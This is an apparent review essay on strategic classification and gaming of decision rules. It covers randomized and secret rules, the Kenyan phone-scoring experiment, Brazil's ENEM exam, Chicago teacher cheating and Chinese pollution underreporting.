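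### Random decisions

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies random decisions in more detail. In one example, half of the agents have a high feature value and are qualified, and the other half have a low value and are not. Acceptance is worth 1 to an agent, and moving from low to high costs 0.5. If the principal accepts only high values, every agent with a low value moves up, and the principal wrongly accepts the unqualified half. No other fixed rule does better. If the principal instead accepts everyone with a high value and a random half of those with a low value, moving up raises an agent's chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which equals the cost of moving. Nobody moves, and the principal is right 75% of the time.

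Random rules can also be worthwhile when a fixed cutoff is perfectly accurate. Braverman and Garg define *efficiency* as accuracy minus what qualified agents spend on gaming. They prove that, for a single feature and a broad class of cost functions, some rule that gives nobody a reason to game achieves the highest possible efficiency.

In the original lender example, good applicants spend an average of 0.20 each to reach the cutoff of 0.7. Half of all applicants are good, so efficiency is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The lender could instead raise the chance of approval steadily from zero at 0.4 to certainty at 0.6. An extra hundredth of a point would then raise an applicant's chance by 0.05 and cost her 0.05, so nobody would gain by gaming. The lender would misclassify 5% of applicants, but efficiency would rise to 0.95. Whether this is an improvement depends on whose interests matter, because the lender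 makes more mistakes and some good applicants are rejected by chance.

Random rules also tempt the principal to cheat. In the first example, once everyone has kept their original feature, the principal knows that those with low values are unqualified, so it would prefer to reject them all. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule more accurate than the best fixed one creates this sort of temptation. Agents who expect the principal to give in will game the rule just as they would a fixed cutoff.

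The law may require principals to treat identical applicants identically, which would rule out lotteries. Random rules also work poorly when several principals use them without coordinating. If two lenders each approve a random half of low scorers, a low scorer who applies to both has a 75% chance of getting at least one loan. She then has less reason to raise her score, but a bad applicant is also more likely to get a loan than either lender intended.

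Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier. A regulator could, for example, limit the information lenders receive, which is easier than making lenders ignore information they already have. In some of their examples, added noise makes the principal more accurate and also equalises its accuracy between two groups with different manipulation costs.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) gives some reason not to rely on randomness alone. In its simulations, firms learn to operate just inside a regulator's limits. The regulator responds with a package that includes randomising its margins and making noisy checks on outcomes, with the same expected number of audits as before. The package reduced consumer harm, and removing the outcome checks raised harm more than removing the randomisation did. A principal that can measure what it cares about, even roughly, may therefore gain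 more from measuring it than from making its rule unpredictable. The simulations can't show how large either effect would be with real firms.

### Secret rules

A principal might keep its rule secret to try to avoid these difficulties. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a firm that guards against gaming as Hardt and colleagues recommend but doesn't publish its rule. Agents guess the rule from the results of people they know. The *price of opacity* is the firm's error rate when agents guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. If it is positive, the firm would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

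A small misunderstanding of the decision rule can cause many mistakes. Take the lender with a cutoff of 0.7 and a gaming cost of 5 per unit, and suppose all applicants believe the cutoff is 0.69. Good applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.69 raise their scores to exactly 0.69, and the lender rejects them all. It also rejects those who start between 0.69 and 0.7, who thought they already qualified. Applicants are wrong about the treatment of only 1% of scores, but the lender misclassifies 20% of applicants. If they instead believe the cutoff is 0.71, most good applicants aim slightly too high and are still accepted. The lender wrongly rejects only the 1% who start between 0.5 and 0.51 and mistakenly think the cutoff is out of reach.

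Ghalme and colleagues call the agents whose outcomes change because of secrecy the *enlargement set*. They prove that a published rule would accept everyone in this set and a secret one would reject them all. Secrecy therefore helps the firm when these people are unqualified and hurts it when they are qualified. If a rule resists gaming well when published, it accepts few unqualified people, so most of the people rejected because of secrecy are qualified. The price of opacity must be positive if the enlargement set contains more than twice as many people as the published rule would misclassify.

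The researchers tested this with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending platform. They simulated how applicants would change six features, such as how much of their card limit they used, after learning about the rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 points even when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. Because the applicants' responses were simulated and the researchers used the platform's own risk scores to decide who was qualified, these figures don't show how much secrecy would raise a real lender's error rate.

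Secrecy also favours people with better information. Prosper's data included a social network, and Ghalme and colleagues used it to simulate what each user would learn from her contacts. In the simulation, one user would have got a loan without changing anything. But almost all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features, and was refused too. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which people learn about a rule mainly from others like themselves, which leads to unfair differences between groups.

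These results don't show that publishing is always best. Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which the price of opacity was negative, and a firm that can predict how applicants will misunderstand its rule can account for that when choosing it. Ghalme and colleagues also mainly compare a secret rule that applicants partly understand with a public rule designed to withstand gaming. A firm that publishes a rule without preparing for gaming may lose accuracy. Björkegren and colleagues have measured the loss from disclosure in an experiment.

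### Metrics that are harder to game

*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that another obvious remedy, reducing the influence of whatever agents can game, can increase gaming. When evaluations set prices, such as wages or interest rates, making the metric somewhat less gameable increases gaming if gameable variation accounts for most of the differences in the metric. When evaluations allocate a fixed number of places by rank, as in admission to a selective school, making the metric less gameable always reduces average gaming.

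A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a metric is the sum of quality, which has a variance of 1, and a gameable component. People differ in the gameable component for reasons unrelated to quality, with a variance of 9, and anyone can raise theirs through effort. A reform then reduces this component's influence on the metric. The table shows gaming effort relative to a pre-reform level of 100.

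| Influence of gameable component | R² for quality | Gaming effort if the metric sets pay | Gaming effort if places go by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 0.31 | 154 | 88 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 167 | 75 |
| 1/10 | 0.92 | 92 | 30 |

Before the reform, employers barely trust the metric, so raising it has little effect on pay. Halving the influence of the gameable component halves how much a unit of effort raises the metric, but employers now give each point three times the weight. The same effort therefore raises pay by more than before. Only a much more thorough reform, as in the last row, brings gaming below its original level.

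When places go by rank, the people with the highest scores get them however much the scores reveal, so trust in the scores doesn't affect the incentive to game them. That incentive depends on how many competitors someone can overtake with an extra unit of effort. As the gameable component shrinks, scores move closer together, so a person overtakes more people with each extra point, but this doesn't make up for the smaller effect of effort on the score.

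A reform can make a metric more informative even while gaming increases, as happens at every step in the table. An employer that tracked both accuracy and gaming would be less likely to cancel a useful reform because gaming rose, or to overlook the extra burden on applicants. Gans and Kominers also find that gaming can improve the matching of people to positions, depending on how prizes are distributed.

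### Competition and the value of gaming ability

The advice to underweight a signal is of little use to a principal with many competitors. Like competing banks, colleges that use the same admission test have no reason to give the scores less weight individually. Frankel and Kartik suggest that admissions may therefore become less accurate as competition among colleges increases. Their model implies that regulation, or an agreement among the colleges, could make admissions more accurate at every college. An agreement would be fragile, though, because each college would gain by quietly giving the scores more weight.

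A principal that cannot commit can still avoid rewarding signals it has reason to distrust. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) studies online platforms where manipulation can make a very high rating less credible than a slightly lower one. It proposes that platforms give sellers exposure based on what their ratings reveal about quality, rather than on the ratings themselves. A seller then gains nothing by paying more for a higher but less credible rating, so in equilibrium higher ratings are at least as credible as lower ones. This rule doesn't require the platform to act against its short-term interest, because the platform already wants to show buyers the sellers it expects to be better. Manipulation can still reduce the differences in credibility between ratings.

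Underweighting can also be a mistake if the principal values gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik consider a principal estimating a weighted average of natural action and gaming ability, where the two are uncorrelated. They find that the principal should give the signal less weight than the fixed-point rule does if gaming ability's share of the average is below a threshold, and more weight if it is above. The threshold is 0.38 when m is 1, 0.50 when m is 2, and 0.73 when m is 10.

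The employer that values both traits equally should therefore use more than the fixed-point weight when m is 1, exactly that weight when m is 2, and less when m is 10.

The principal may also care about the manipulation itself. A school that wants pupils to study might give a test more weight than accurate grading would require, because the extra weight makes them work harder. A government deciding who qualifies for a benefit might give a signal less weight than accurate screening would require, because it wants citizens to spend less time and money on qualifying.

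## Experiments in which people are paid to game a rule

Whether a principal gains by underweighting a signal depends on how people respond to decision rules. Most of the studies described so far assumed or simulated that response, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured it in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026). They paid people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones, designed decision rules that accounted for the changes, and then tested the rules on the participants. They know of no earlier work that tested such rules on real people who could game them.

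### The Kenyan experiment

Many Kenyan lenders score borrowers by their phone use, and around the time of Björkegren and colleagues' experiment, 27% of the country's adults had an outstanding digital loan. Some borrowers game the scores. One fraudster spent months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending to their participants, so they built an app that paid out cash instead. It ran in the background on 1,557 people's phones and recorded over 1,000 features of their behaviour, including their calls, texts, battery use and movements.

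Each week, the app offered every participant a "challenge". In some weeks this was a flat payment, which let the researchers observe participants' natural actions. In other weeks the app paid for each instance of one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, and sometimes deducted money for each action.

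The last weeks of the experiment resembled a real scoring system. A typical challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner. Others rewarded people who appeared intelligent, married or good with technology. The researchers already had the right answers from an earlier survey and each participant's first week of phone use, so participants could not change those answers during a challenge, and any response to the challenge was gaming.

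Participants were randomly assigned to face either a standard rule or one designed to withstand gaming, and to have the rule either disclosed or kept secret. When the rule was secret, participants knew only which trait the app was meant to detect. When it was disclosed, they saw the formula in plain words, such as how much they would gain for every ten calls, and could use a calculator to see what they would earn.

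### Building the response into the rule

A standard regression chooses the weights that best predict a trait from people's natural behaviour. The estimator in the Kenyan study chooses the weights that would predict best after people had responded to those same weights. With a single behaviour, a person with natural action x and gaming ability γ responds to a weight of β by moving to x + βγ/c, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The principal therefore chooses β and a constant α to minimise the average of

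(y − α − β(x + βγ/c))²,

where y is the trait. This is the commitment rule from the linear model, with 1/c in place of m, but the costs now come from data. The principal doesn't know each person's γ when it applies the rule, so it averages over the range of abilities found in the earlier weeks.

Björkegren and colleagues first illustrate the method with a simulation. In it, the trait depends almost entirely on the first of three behaviours, which is also the easiest to change. A random half of the people are ten times as good at gaming as the other half. The losses below are average squared errors. A principal that ignored the behaviours and predicted the average for everybody would have a loss of about 10.

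| Rule | Loss on the data used to fit it | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| First refit, on the latest data | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Second refit, on the latest data | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| After 1,000 refits, each on all data so far | 7.98 | 7.19 |
| Robust rule | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Most of the regression's loss in use can be calculated from how gamers respond to the weight of 3 it gives the first behaviour. Weak gamers raise that behaviour by 3 units and strong gamers by 30, which raises their predicted traits by 9 and 90 respectively. This inflation contributes a loss of about 4,090, the average of 9² and 90². If the principal subtracted the average inflation from everyone, the correction would still be about 40 too small for strong gamers and 40 too large for weak ones, leaving a loss of about 1,640.

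Refitting the regression on the latest data makes it alternate between two bad rules. After the first round, the first behaviour mostly reflects gaming ability, so the regression drops it and relies on the other two. People then game those two and stop gaming the first, which makes the first look like an excellent predictor again. The cycle is still going after 1,000 rounds.

The robust rule avoids this by giving small weights to the first two behaviours and almost none to the third. Gaming therefore raises its predictions by only 0.2 for weak gamers and 2.1 for strong ones. The rule predicts much worse than the regression when nobody games, but much better when people do.

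The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, dated August 2026, adds a version in which the principal keeps all its old data and refits on everything. Its loss falls to about 10 after two refits and eventually to 7.19, close to the robust rule's 6.86. A principal that can tolerate a couple of disastrous rounds may therefore do nearly as well without measuring any costs. The researchers chose the simulation as an extreme case to show how much harm gaming can do, and it assumes the principal knows exactly how gaming ability is distributed.

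### What people could fake

The single-behaviour payments showed large differences in how easily people could change what the app recorded. The table shows how many extra actions a typical participant would take in a week if paid one US cent for each one, based on the estimated costs.

| Behaviour | Extra actions per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 18 |
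| Calls made | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Calls made that nobody answered | 0.5 |
| Different people who sent a text | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap, and participants can ask friends to reply to them. Calls cost more, and getting other people to make them is harder. Complex measures, such as how much someone's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. The individual estimates are rough. For example, directly comparing participants with and without the payment gives 25 extra texts for each cent offered, with a standard error of 16. But there is strong evidence that people responded to the payments in general, and their responses were roughly proportional to the amount offered, as the estimator assumes. They seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards.

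Participants also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Most of this variation was invisible to the researchers. People who rated their own technical skills as advanced were only 9% better at gaming than the rest, so a lender could not correct for gaming ability by asking people about their technical skills.

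People differed most in how far they changed the behaviours that were easiest to change on average. The features with the largest responses are therefore the most muddled signals of type.

People gamed much more effectively when they knew the rule. Across the final challenges, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when the rule was disclosed, compared with 39% when it was secret. For example, the standard rule for income rewarded people for sending fewer texts. Participants who had to guess how high earners behave seem to have sent more, although that difference could be due to chance.

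### The cost of disclosure

For each participant, the researchers compared the payment the rule produced with the payment the person should have received given their actual trait. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) across eight traits.

| | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, disclosing it raised error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), while disclosing the robust rule instead raised error by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The robust rule's own error was 11% higher when it was disclosed than when it was secret. A July 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported the first two increases as 17% and 6%, and those older figures still circulate.

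Among participants who knew the rule, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). In the income challenge alone, the robust rule's advantage was 19 cents, which could easily be chance because fewer than a hundred people faced each disclosed rule. When the rules were secret, the two performed about equally well.

The standard income rule paid about 0.6 cents for each call made and deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent. The estimator's robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.1 cents, and used evening texts instead of texts received because they are harder to manipulate.

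The results differ from those of the Prosper loan simulations, where secrecy increased the lender's errors. One likely reason is that the loan applicants aimed for a cutoff, so a good applicant who slightly misjudged it could lose the whole loan. The Kenyan payments rose and fell gradually, and a participant who misjudged the rule lost only a few cents. Secrecy may therefore be safer for a principal that sets an amount than for one that accepts or rejects people.

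### How far to trust the estimates

The appendix repeats the comparison using only participants who had never been paid for any of the behaviours in the rule they faced. The disclosed robust rule still beats the disclosed standard one, with an error of $4.11 compared with $4.68. But disclosure does not measurably increase the standard rule's error in this group. The error is higher when the rule is secret, at $5.12, though that figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 45 cents. Still, the experiment gives stronger evidence that the robust rule is the better one to disclose than that disclosing the standard rule increases its error by 23%.

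The phone data also predicted some traits very poorly, with an R² of only about 0.03 for income and intelligence. Björkegren and colleagues attribute this to the small, fairly similar group of participants and the short observation period. In the intelligence challenge, the ideal payment was $10 for people with above-average test scores and nothing for the rest. Paying everyone $5 would have been wrong by $5 each time, and the best standard rule had a predicted error of $4.97 even without gaming. Gaming can't destroy much information in a signal this weak, so the experiment is better evidence of how much error gaming adds to a rule than of how much of a good signal would survive.

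The choice of traits probably exaggerates the differences between the rules. After preregistering their plan with the AEA RCT Registry, a database of economic experiments, Björkegren and colleagues added the criterion that the standard and robust rules for a trait should differ enough to make a comparison worthwhile. They acknowledge that this favours traits whose standard rules are easy to game. They also chose their initial assumption about the amount of hidden variation in gaming ability partly to make the two rules differ. These choices are sensible for a test with a limited budget, but a lender should not expect the same gain for a typical trait.

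The behavioural model predicted the error of the disclosed robust rule well ($4.02, against an actual $4.13) but greatly overestimated that of the disclosed standard rule ($7.78, against an actual $4.64). It seems to have exaggerated the strongest responses. According to the estimated costs, the standard income rule would lead a typical participant to send 11 fewer texts and make one more call, adding only about 5 cents to her payment. Most of the predicted loss of accuracy must therefore come from a few people who respond far more.

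But when Björkegren and colleagues left hidden differences in gaming ability out of their model, it ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody changed their behaviour. This supports Frankel and Kartik's claim that the damage comes from uneven gaming, though only indirectly, since Björkegren's team compared forecasts for a limited set of rules.

### Cheaper ways to make a rule robust

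Measuring costs through months of randomised payments is expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues used their model to simulate alternatives. They asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. For income, a robust rule built from the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave, but for intelligence it was no better than the standard rule.

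A lender could also exclude whatever seems easy to fake. In the simulations, a standard rule restricted to the half of the behaviours that were harder to fake had an error of $3.60 for income after disclosure, compared with $3.88 for the unrestricted rule and $3.59 for the robust one. For intelligence, the restricted rule did slightly worse than the unrestricted one because it dropped useful behaviours. Excluding gameable features may be good enough where other features carry similar information. Where they don't, the robust rule is more useful because it can keep a gameable feature at a reduced weight.

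Retraining looked less promising. With the measured costs, repeated retraining approached the robust rule's performance after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, the retrained rule ended up performing worse than the original. All these comparisons come from the model that overestimated the errors of standard rules, so the rankings are more believable than the sizes of the differences.

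### When the principal is a person

In the Kenyan experiment, a computer applied fixed weights, but many principals are people who must decide for themselves how much to trust a signal. Holmström's theory of career concerns assumes that they discount the signal by exactly the right amount, but laboratory evidence suggests that they often don't.

*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on prices in a prediction market, where people trade on what they expect to happen. Some traders may want to move the price to influence the decision. When the market contained such traders, managers relied too little on the information in its prices. Merely suspecting manipulation also led managers to choose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated anything. Entrants in the laboratory study of signal jamming made a similar mistake.

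Extra distrust helps a principal only if agents know about it and game less as a result, as they do under the commitment rule. When nobody is manipulating the signal, a suspicious manager ignores good information for no benefit. Gaming can therefore harm a human principal both by corrupting some signals and by making the principal ignore sound ones.

### Larger stakes and longer learning

The Kenyan payments averaged between $3 and $4 a week under disclosed rules. This is close to the typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80, although participants did not have to repay the money. The experiment is therefore fairly informative about small loans but much less so about mortgages or jobs.

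Extrapolating the estimated model to larger prizes requires assuming that costs keep the same shape. Under that assumption, if every payment were ten times as large, people would change their behaviour by ten times as much, and the distortion would be ten times as large relative to the prize. Real costs could differ. People can only make so many calls, which would limit the response, but a large enough prize might make it worthwhile to buy a second phone or write a program that sends texts automatically, after which each extra text would take almost no effort.

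Each challenge lasted about a week, and participants who had seen the disclosed rule for a trait never later received a secret challenge for the same trait. This made the comparison between secret and disclosed rules cleaner, but it also prevented learning that helps people work out secret rules in practice. The fraudster with the 30 SIM cards needed months to work out his lender's rule. Real borrowers can also share what they learn, so the advantage of a secret rule would probably shrink over time.

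People may also discover easier ways to fake a behaviour. Participants in the experiment found it almost impossible to change the average length of their calls. But one person surveyed about likely responses planned to earn money by the second by calling a friend and leaving "the line open for the entire day". If borrowers did this, average call length would become one of the easiest behaviours to fake instead of one of the hardest, and a rule that relied on it because of the old estimates would fail. A lender would therefore have to re-estimate from time to time how hard each behaviour is to fake. Björkegren and colleagues provide a version of their estimator for rules already in use, in which the principal varies the weights at random and observes how people respond.

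## Observed cases in which a measurement gained higher stakes

Participants in the Kenyan experiment could earn a few dollars and had about a week to respond to each rule. Students who want a place at a selective university have much more to gain and can prepare for years. Brazil is an unusually good place to study how such stakes affect a signal, because a national school exam became an admission exam at different times in different states.

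### A school test becomes an admission exam

The Brazilian government created the ENEM exam in 1998 to inform the public about high schools' performance. In 2009 it redesigned the exam so that universities could use it to select students. Brazil's federal universities are free, prestigious and highly selective, and they admit students on test scores alone. Each used to set its own entrance exam and could choose when to switch to the ENEM. Those in São Paulo switched immediately, while those in Rio de Janeiro mostly waited until 2013. About four-fifths of federal university students stay in their home state, so for several years the ENEM mattered much more to ambitious students in São Paulo than to those in Rio.

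Reyes and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the effect of higher stakes, with a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose the gap between private and public school students' scores grew by 0.15 in states that had just switched and by 0.04 in states that hadn't. The 0.04 must have some other cause, such as a harder exam that year, so subtracting it leaves 0.11 as the estimated effect of the higher stakes. This assumes that the gap would have grown equally in both groups of states if none had switched.

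Many more people took the ENEM once it could get them into university, which would have changed average scores even if nobody had prepared differently. Reyes and colleagues therefore looked only at final-year students in 3,276 schools where a large share of students took the exam in every year from 2005 to 2015, both before and after it became an admission exam. That left 2.5 million students, or 6% of everyone who took the exam between 2009 and 2017. Within this group, the switch had no measurable effect on how many students took the exam, how rich their families were, or how educated their parents were.

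Before the switch, private school students scored 1.23 standard deviations higher than public school students on average. Reyes and colleagues estimate that allocating all federal places by the ENEM, rather than none, widened this gap by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 9%. Private school students' scores rose, while public school students' scores hardly changed. The increase was enough for a private school student who would previously have just qualified for a federal programme of middling selectivity to qualify for one at the 58th percentile.

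Theory predicts that higher stakes make scores less informative about students' natural actions, here meaning how they would have done on an exam that didn't matter to them. But universities want to know who will do well in college. Reyes and colleagues linked the scores of about 1.3 million students to college records up to 2019 and found that the scores had become better at predicting how well students did there. The table shows the correlations before the switch and the estimated effect of allocating every federal place by the ENEM.

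| Outcome | Correlation with score before the switch | Change | Change among students in the same programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in any college | 0.372 | +0.036 | |
| Earned a degree by 2019 | 0.257 | +0.033 | +0.038 |
| Stayed in college for three years | 0.142 | +0.033 | +0.043 |
| Finished the programme within five years | 0.071 | +0.044 | +0.035 |
| Share of credits completed | 0.214 | +0.003 | +0.014 |

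Reyes and colleagues describe the increases for persistence and graduation as roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the measure. The correlation with finishing within five years rose by 62%, but from a very low level. The change in the share of credits completed could easily be due to chance. The scores remained weak predictors of persistence. R² for staying in college for three years rose from about 0.02 to 0.03.

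Some of these correlations could have risen even if the scores became no more informative about students. Once universities admit people by ENEM score, a high score helps a student get into college, and perhaps into a programme that few people drop out of. The last column therefore compares only students in the same major at the same college. The increases in persistence and graduation are about as large there, so better placements don't seem to explain them. This comparison is still valid only if students' choices of programme don't distort the results, which Reyes and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

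The within-programme results are also statistically stronger. Brazil has only 27 states, and standard tests can overstate statistical significance with so few. Under a stricter test, the overall increases for earning a degree and for finishing within five years could be due to chance (p = 0.14 for both), but the within-programme increases are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 and 0.03).

The evidence on earnings is inconclusive, so it is unclear whether an employer would have learned more from the high-stakes scores. Scores became more strongly correlated with hourly wages but less strongly with their logarithm, and neither change is statistically significant under the stricter test. Reyes and colleagues had wages for only about a quarter of the students, all from 2016 to 2018, when many of the others were still at college.

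### What the preparation taught

Reyes and colleagues conclude that preparing for the ENEM gave students broad academic skills, or revealed skills they already had. Preparation seems to have caused much of the increase in private school scores. The gap between public schools and private schools with test-focused curricula grew by 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 for private schools in general.

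Private school students improved relative to public school students in all seven areas of mathematics and in 29 of 30 narrower skills. If their schools had mainly taught tricks, the gains should have been limited to a few predictable kinds of question. Reyes and colleagues also compared the exam with a test preparation company's study guide. Private school students' lead grew by 2.5 percentage points on mathematics questions that required a concept from the guide and by 2.3 points on the other mathematics questions, a difference that chance could easily explain.

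In mathematics and language, but not in the sciences or social sciences, the skills on which private school students gained most also tended to be better predictors of success at college. For three-year persistence, this pattern mostly disappeared after adjusting for how many students got each question right. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than the breadth of the improvement.

Part of the extra information was about students' backgrounds. Richer students have better access to test preparation and are also more likely to finish college for other reasons, such as being able to pay for it. When Reyes and colleagues controlled for private schooling, family income, parental education and race, the increase in the correlation between scores and three-year persistence shrank by 37%. When they also compared students only with others from the same high school, it shrank by more than 80%.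 A university that took an applicant's school fully into account would have learned little more about persistence from the high-stakes scores. Brazil's federal universities reserved some places for disadvantaged groups but otherwise looked only at scores, so the information was new to them.

The old ENEM wasn't free of gaming either. Many students were already preparing for the universities' own entrance exams, and the government had designed the new ENEM to match the school curriculum more closely than many of those exams did. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from redirecting preparation towards more useful material. Scores on a low-stakes exam also depend partly on which students make an effort, so students may have tried harder once the ENEM mattered more, though Reyes and colleagues couldn't observe this.

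### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Chicago's public schools raised the stakes of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills in 1996, and some teachers responded by changing their pupils' answers. The city had previously used the test mainly to tell teachers and parents how children were doing. In 1996 it began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and a school on probation could eventually lose its entire staff. The city soon also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low.

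Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched for cheating in pupils' test answers from about 40,000 classes between 1993 and 2000. They looked for two signs. The first was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, since gains from cheating don't carry over as learning does. The second was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions, or a class doing well on hard questions and badly on easy ones.

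Either sign can occur by chance, and in most classes the two were only weakly related. But classes with the oddest answers also had the suspicious rise and fall in scores far more often than expected. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating by teachers or other staff, and estimated that such cheating happened in 4 to 5% of classes each year. When they randomly reassigned pupils to imaginary classes and ran the same analysis, they found no evidence of cheating.

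In 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows how much each group's reading scores had risen since the previous year on each test. The average citywide rise on the original test was 14.3 points.

| Classes | Rise on original test | Rise on retest |
|---|---|---|
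| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspected of cheating to hide poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large rise but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the original scores, the likely cheaters ranked above the classes with normal answers, although their pupils had learned less. The second group appeared slightly better than average, but its pupils had made only about half the usual progress. The classes with normal answers also had unusually high original scores but kept their gains, so bad luck on the retest can't explain the large falls. The groups were small, with 17 to 39 classes each. The likely cheaters were also the most suspicious cases Jacob and Levitt could find, so typical cheating probably distorted scores less.

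Cheating increased after the 1996 reforms in classes with low previous scores, which were the most likely to face penalties, but not in average or high-scoring ones. It was also about 65% less likely in classes that combined several grades, probably because their teachers would have had to alter answers to two different tests.

Jacob and Levitt did not measure how much less informative the city's scores became overall. If about 95% of classes were honest, the scores may still have been a reasonable guide to the average school. They would be less reliable for anyone who wanted to reward the teachers with the largest gains, since cheating can put a class near the top.

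### Pollution readings in China

China's central government judged local officials partly on air quality but relied on those officials to measure it. Local offices submitted figures that nobody else checked, so they could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. From about 2013, monitoring stations sent their readings to the central government automatically and in real time. The equipment and method for measuring PM10, a common type of particle pollution, stayed the same. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the effects of taking control of the readings away from local officials.

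Greenstone and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design*, comparing readings from just before and just after automation at 654 stations in 123 cities. Automating a station would not change the actual pollution, so a sudden jump in the readings would suggest that officials had been underreporting. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, 35% of the average reading after automation, while satellite measurements of particles in the air showed no jump. The old figures had therefore left out about a third of the pollution.

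The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that automated exactly on their deadline. Officials in cities that automated earlier might have tried to hide the jump by picking a date when the air was about to get cleaner. Officials also seem to have manipulated mainly the readings that affected the official pollution index. PM10 determined the index more than 90% of the time. Readings for nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected it, rose by only 6%, and those for sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

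Underreporting varied too much between cities for the central government to have corrected the old figures by adding 35 to each one. Among 74 cities with good enough data to study individually, Greenstone and colleagues found clear underreporting in 33. In 12 cities, the jump was more than 75 micrograms. Underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. The share of a city's officials convicted of corruption did little to predict which cities had underreported.

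After automation, the readings varied more from month to month and matched the satellite data more closely, which is direct evidence that they had become more informative. Greenstone and colleagues then used the new readings, along with satellite and weather data, to estimate what the old ones should have been. The corrected average was 29% higher than the reported one. A principal with an independent measure can therefore sometimes correct a corrupted signal years later.

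Residents had relied on the old figures too. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20%. The government was also publicising air pollution more at the time, so the new readings may not have caused all of these increases.

### What decides the direction

Gaming made the Brazilian scores more informative and the Chicago scores and Chinese readings less informative. The main difference is whether the ability to improve the signal was related to what the signal was used to infer. A student who can raise her ENEM score by studying is likely to be good at studying in college. But a teacher's willingness to change answer sheets does not indicate better teaching, and an official can lower a pollution reading without making the air cleaner.

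Reyes and colleagues model a student's test score as the sum of her ability on the test, her gain from preparation, and luck. Preparation can strengthen the link between scores and college success if students who would do well at college anyway prepare more, or if preparing teaches students something useful for college. Either is enough unless an opposite effect outweighs it, such as weaker students having more to gain from preparation.

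Preparation also spreads scores out, which lowers their correlation with success unless the extra points carry enough information. Suppose gaming adds an amount to each person's signal that is unrelated to the original signal and has half its standard deviation. The standard deviation of the new signal is then √1.25, or about 1.12, times that of the old one. If the original signal has a correlation of r with the outcome and the added amounts have a correlation of g, the new signal's correlation is

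(r + 0.5g) / 1.12.

This is higher than r if g is more than about 0.24 times r. For three-year persistence in Brazil, r was 0.14, so the scores would have become more informative if the correlation between points gained through preparation and persistence was more than about 0.03.

A signal that already measures exactly what the principal wants to know is much harder to improve. A pollution monitor that nobody has tampered with has an r close to 1. Any added amount that is unrelated to the monitor's reading is then also unrelated to the pollution, so g is about 0 and the correlation falls to 0.89. Gaming is therefore more likely to help when a principal uses a narrow measure to predict something broad, like success at college, than when the principal measures something directly.

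The ENEM was originally a measure of schools. Coaching may have made it a worse guide to how well schools taught, even as it became a better guide to how their students would do at college. Reyes and colleagues tested only how well it predicted student outcomes. They also point out that inequality grew as the exam became more informative, because private school students gained most of the extra points.

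Many studies have found that high stakes lead schools to teach narrow skills or to influence which pupils take a test, and that gains on high-stakes tests don't always carry over to low-stakes ones. According to Reyes and colleagues, their study is the first in this literature to compare how well high-stakes and low-stakes scores predict later outcomes. A gain that doesn't carry over to another test could still predict success at college, so the earlier studies don't contradict the Brazilian result. However, that result is the only one of its kind, and it comes from an exam designed to reward what students learn at school.

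### Manipulation that nobody notices

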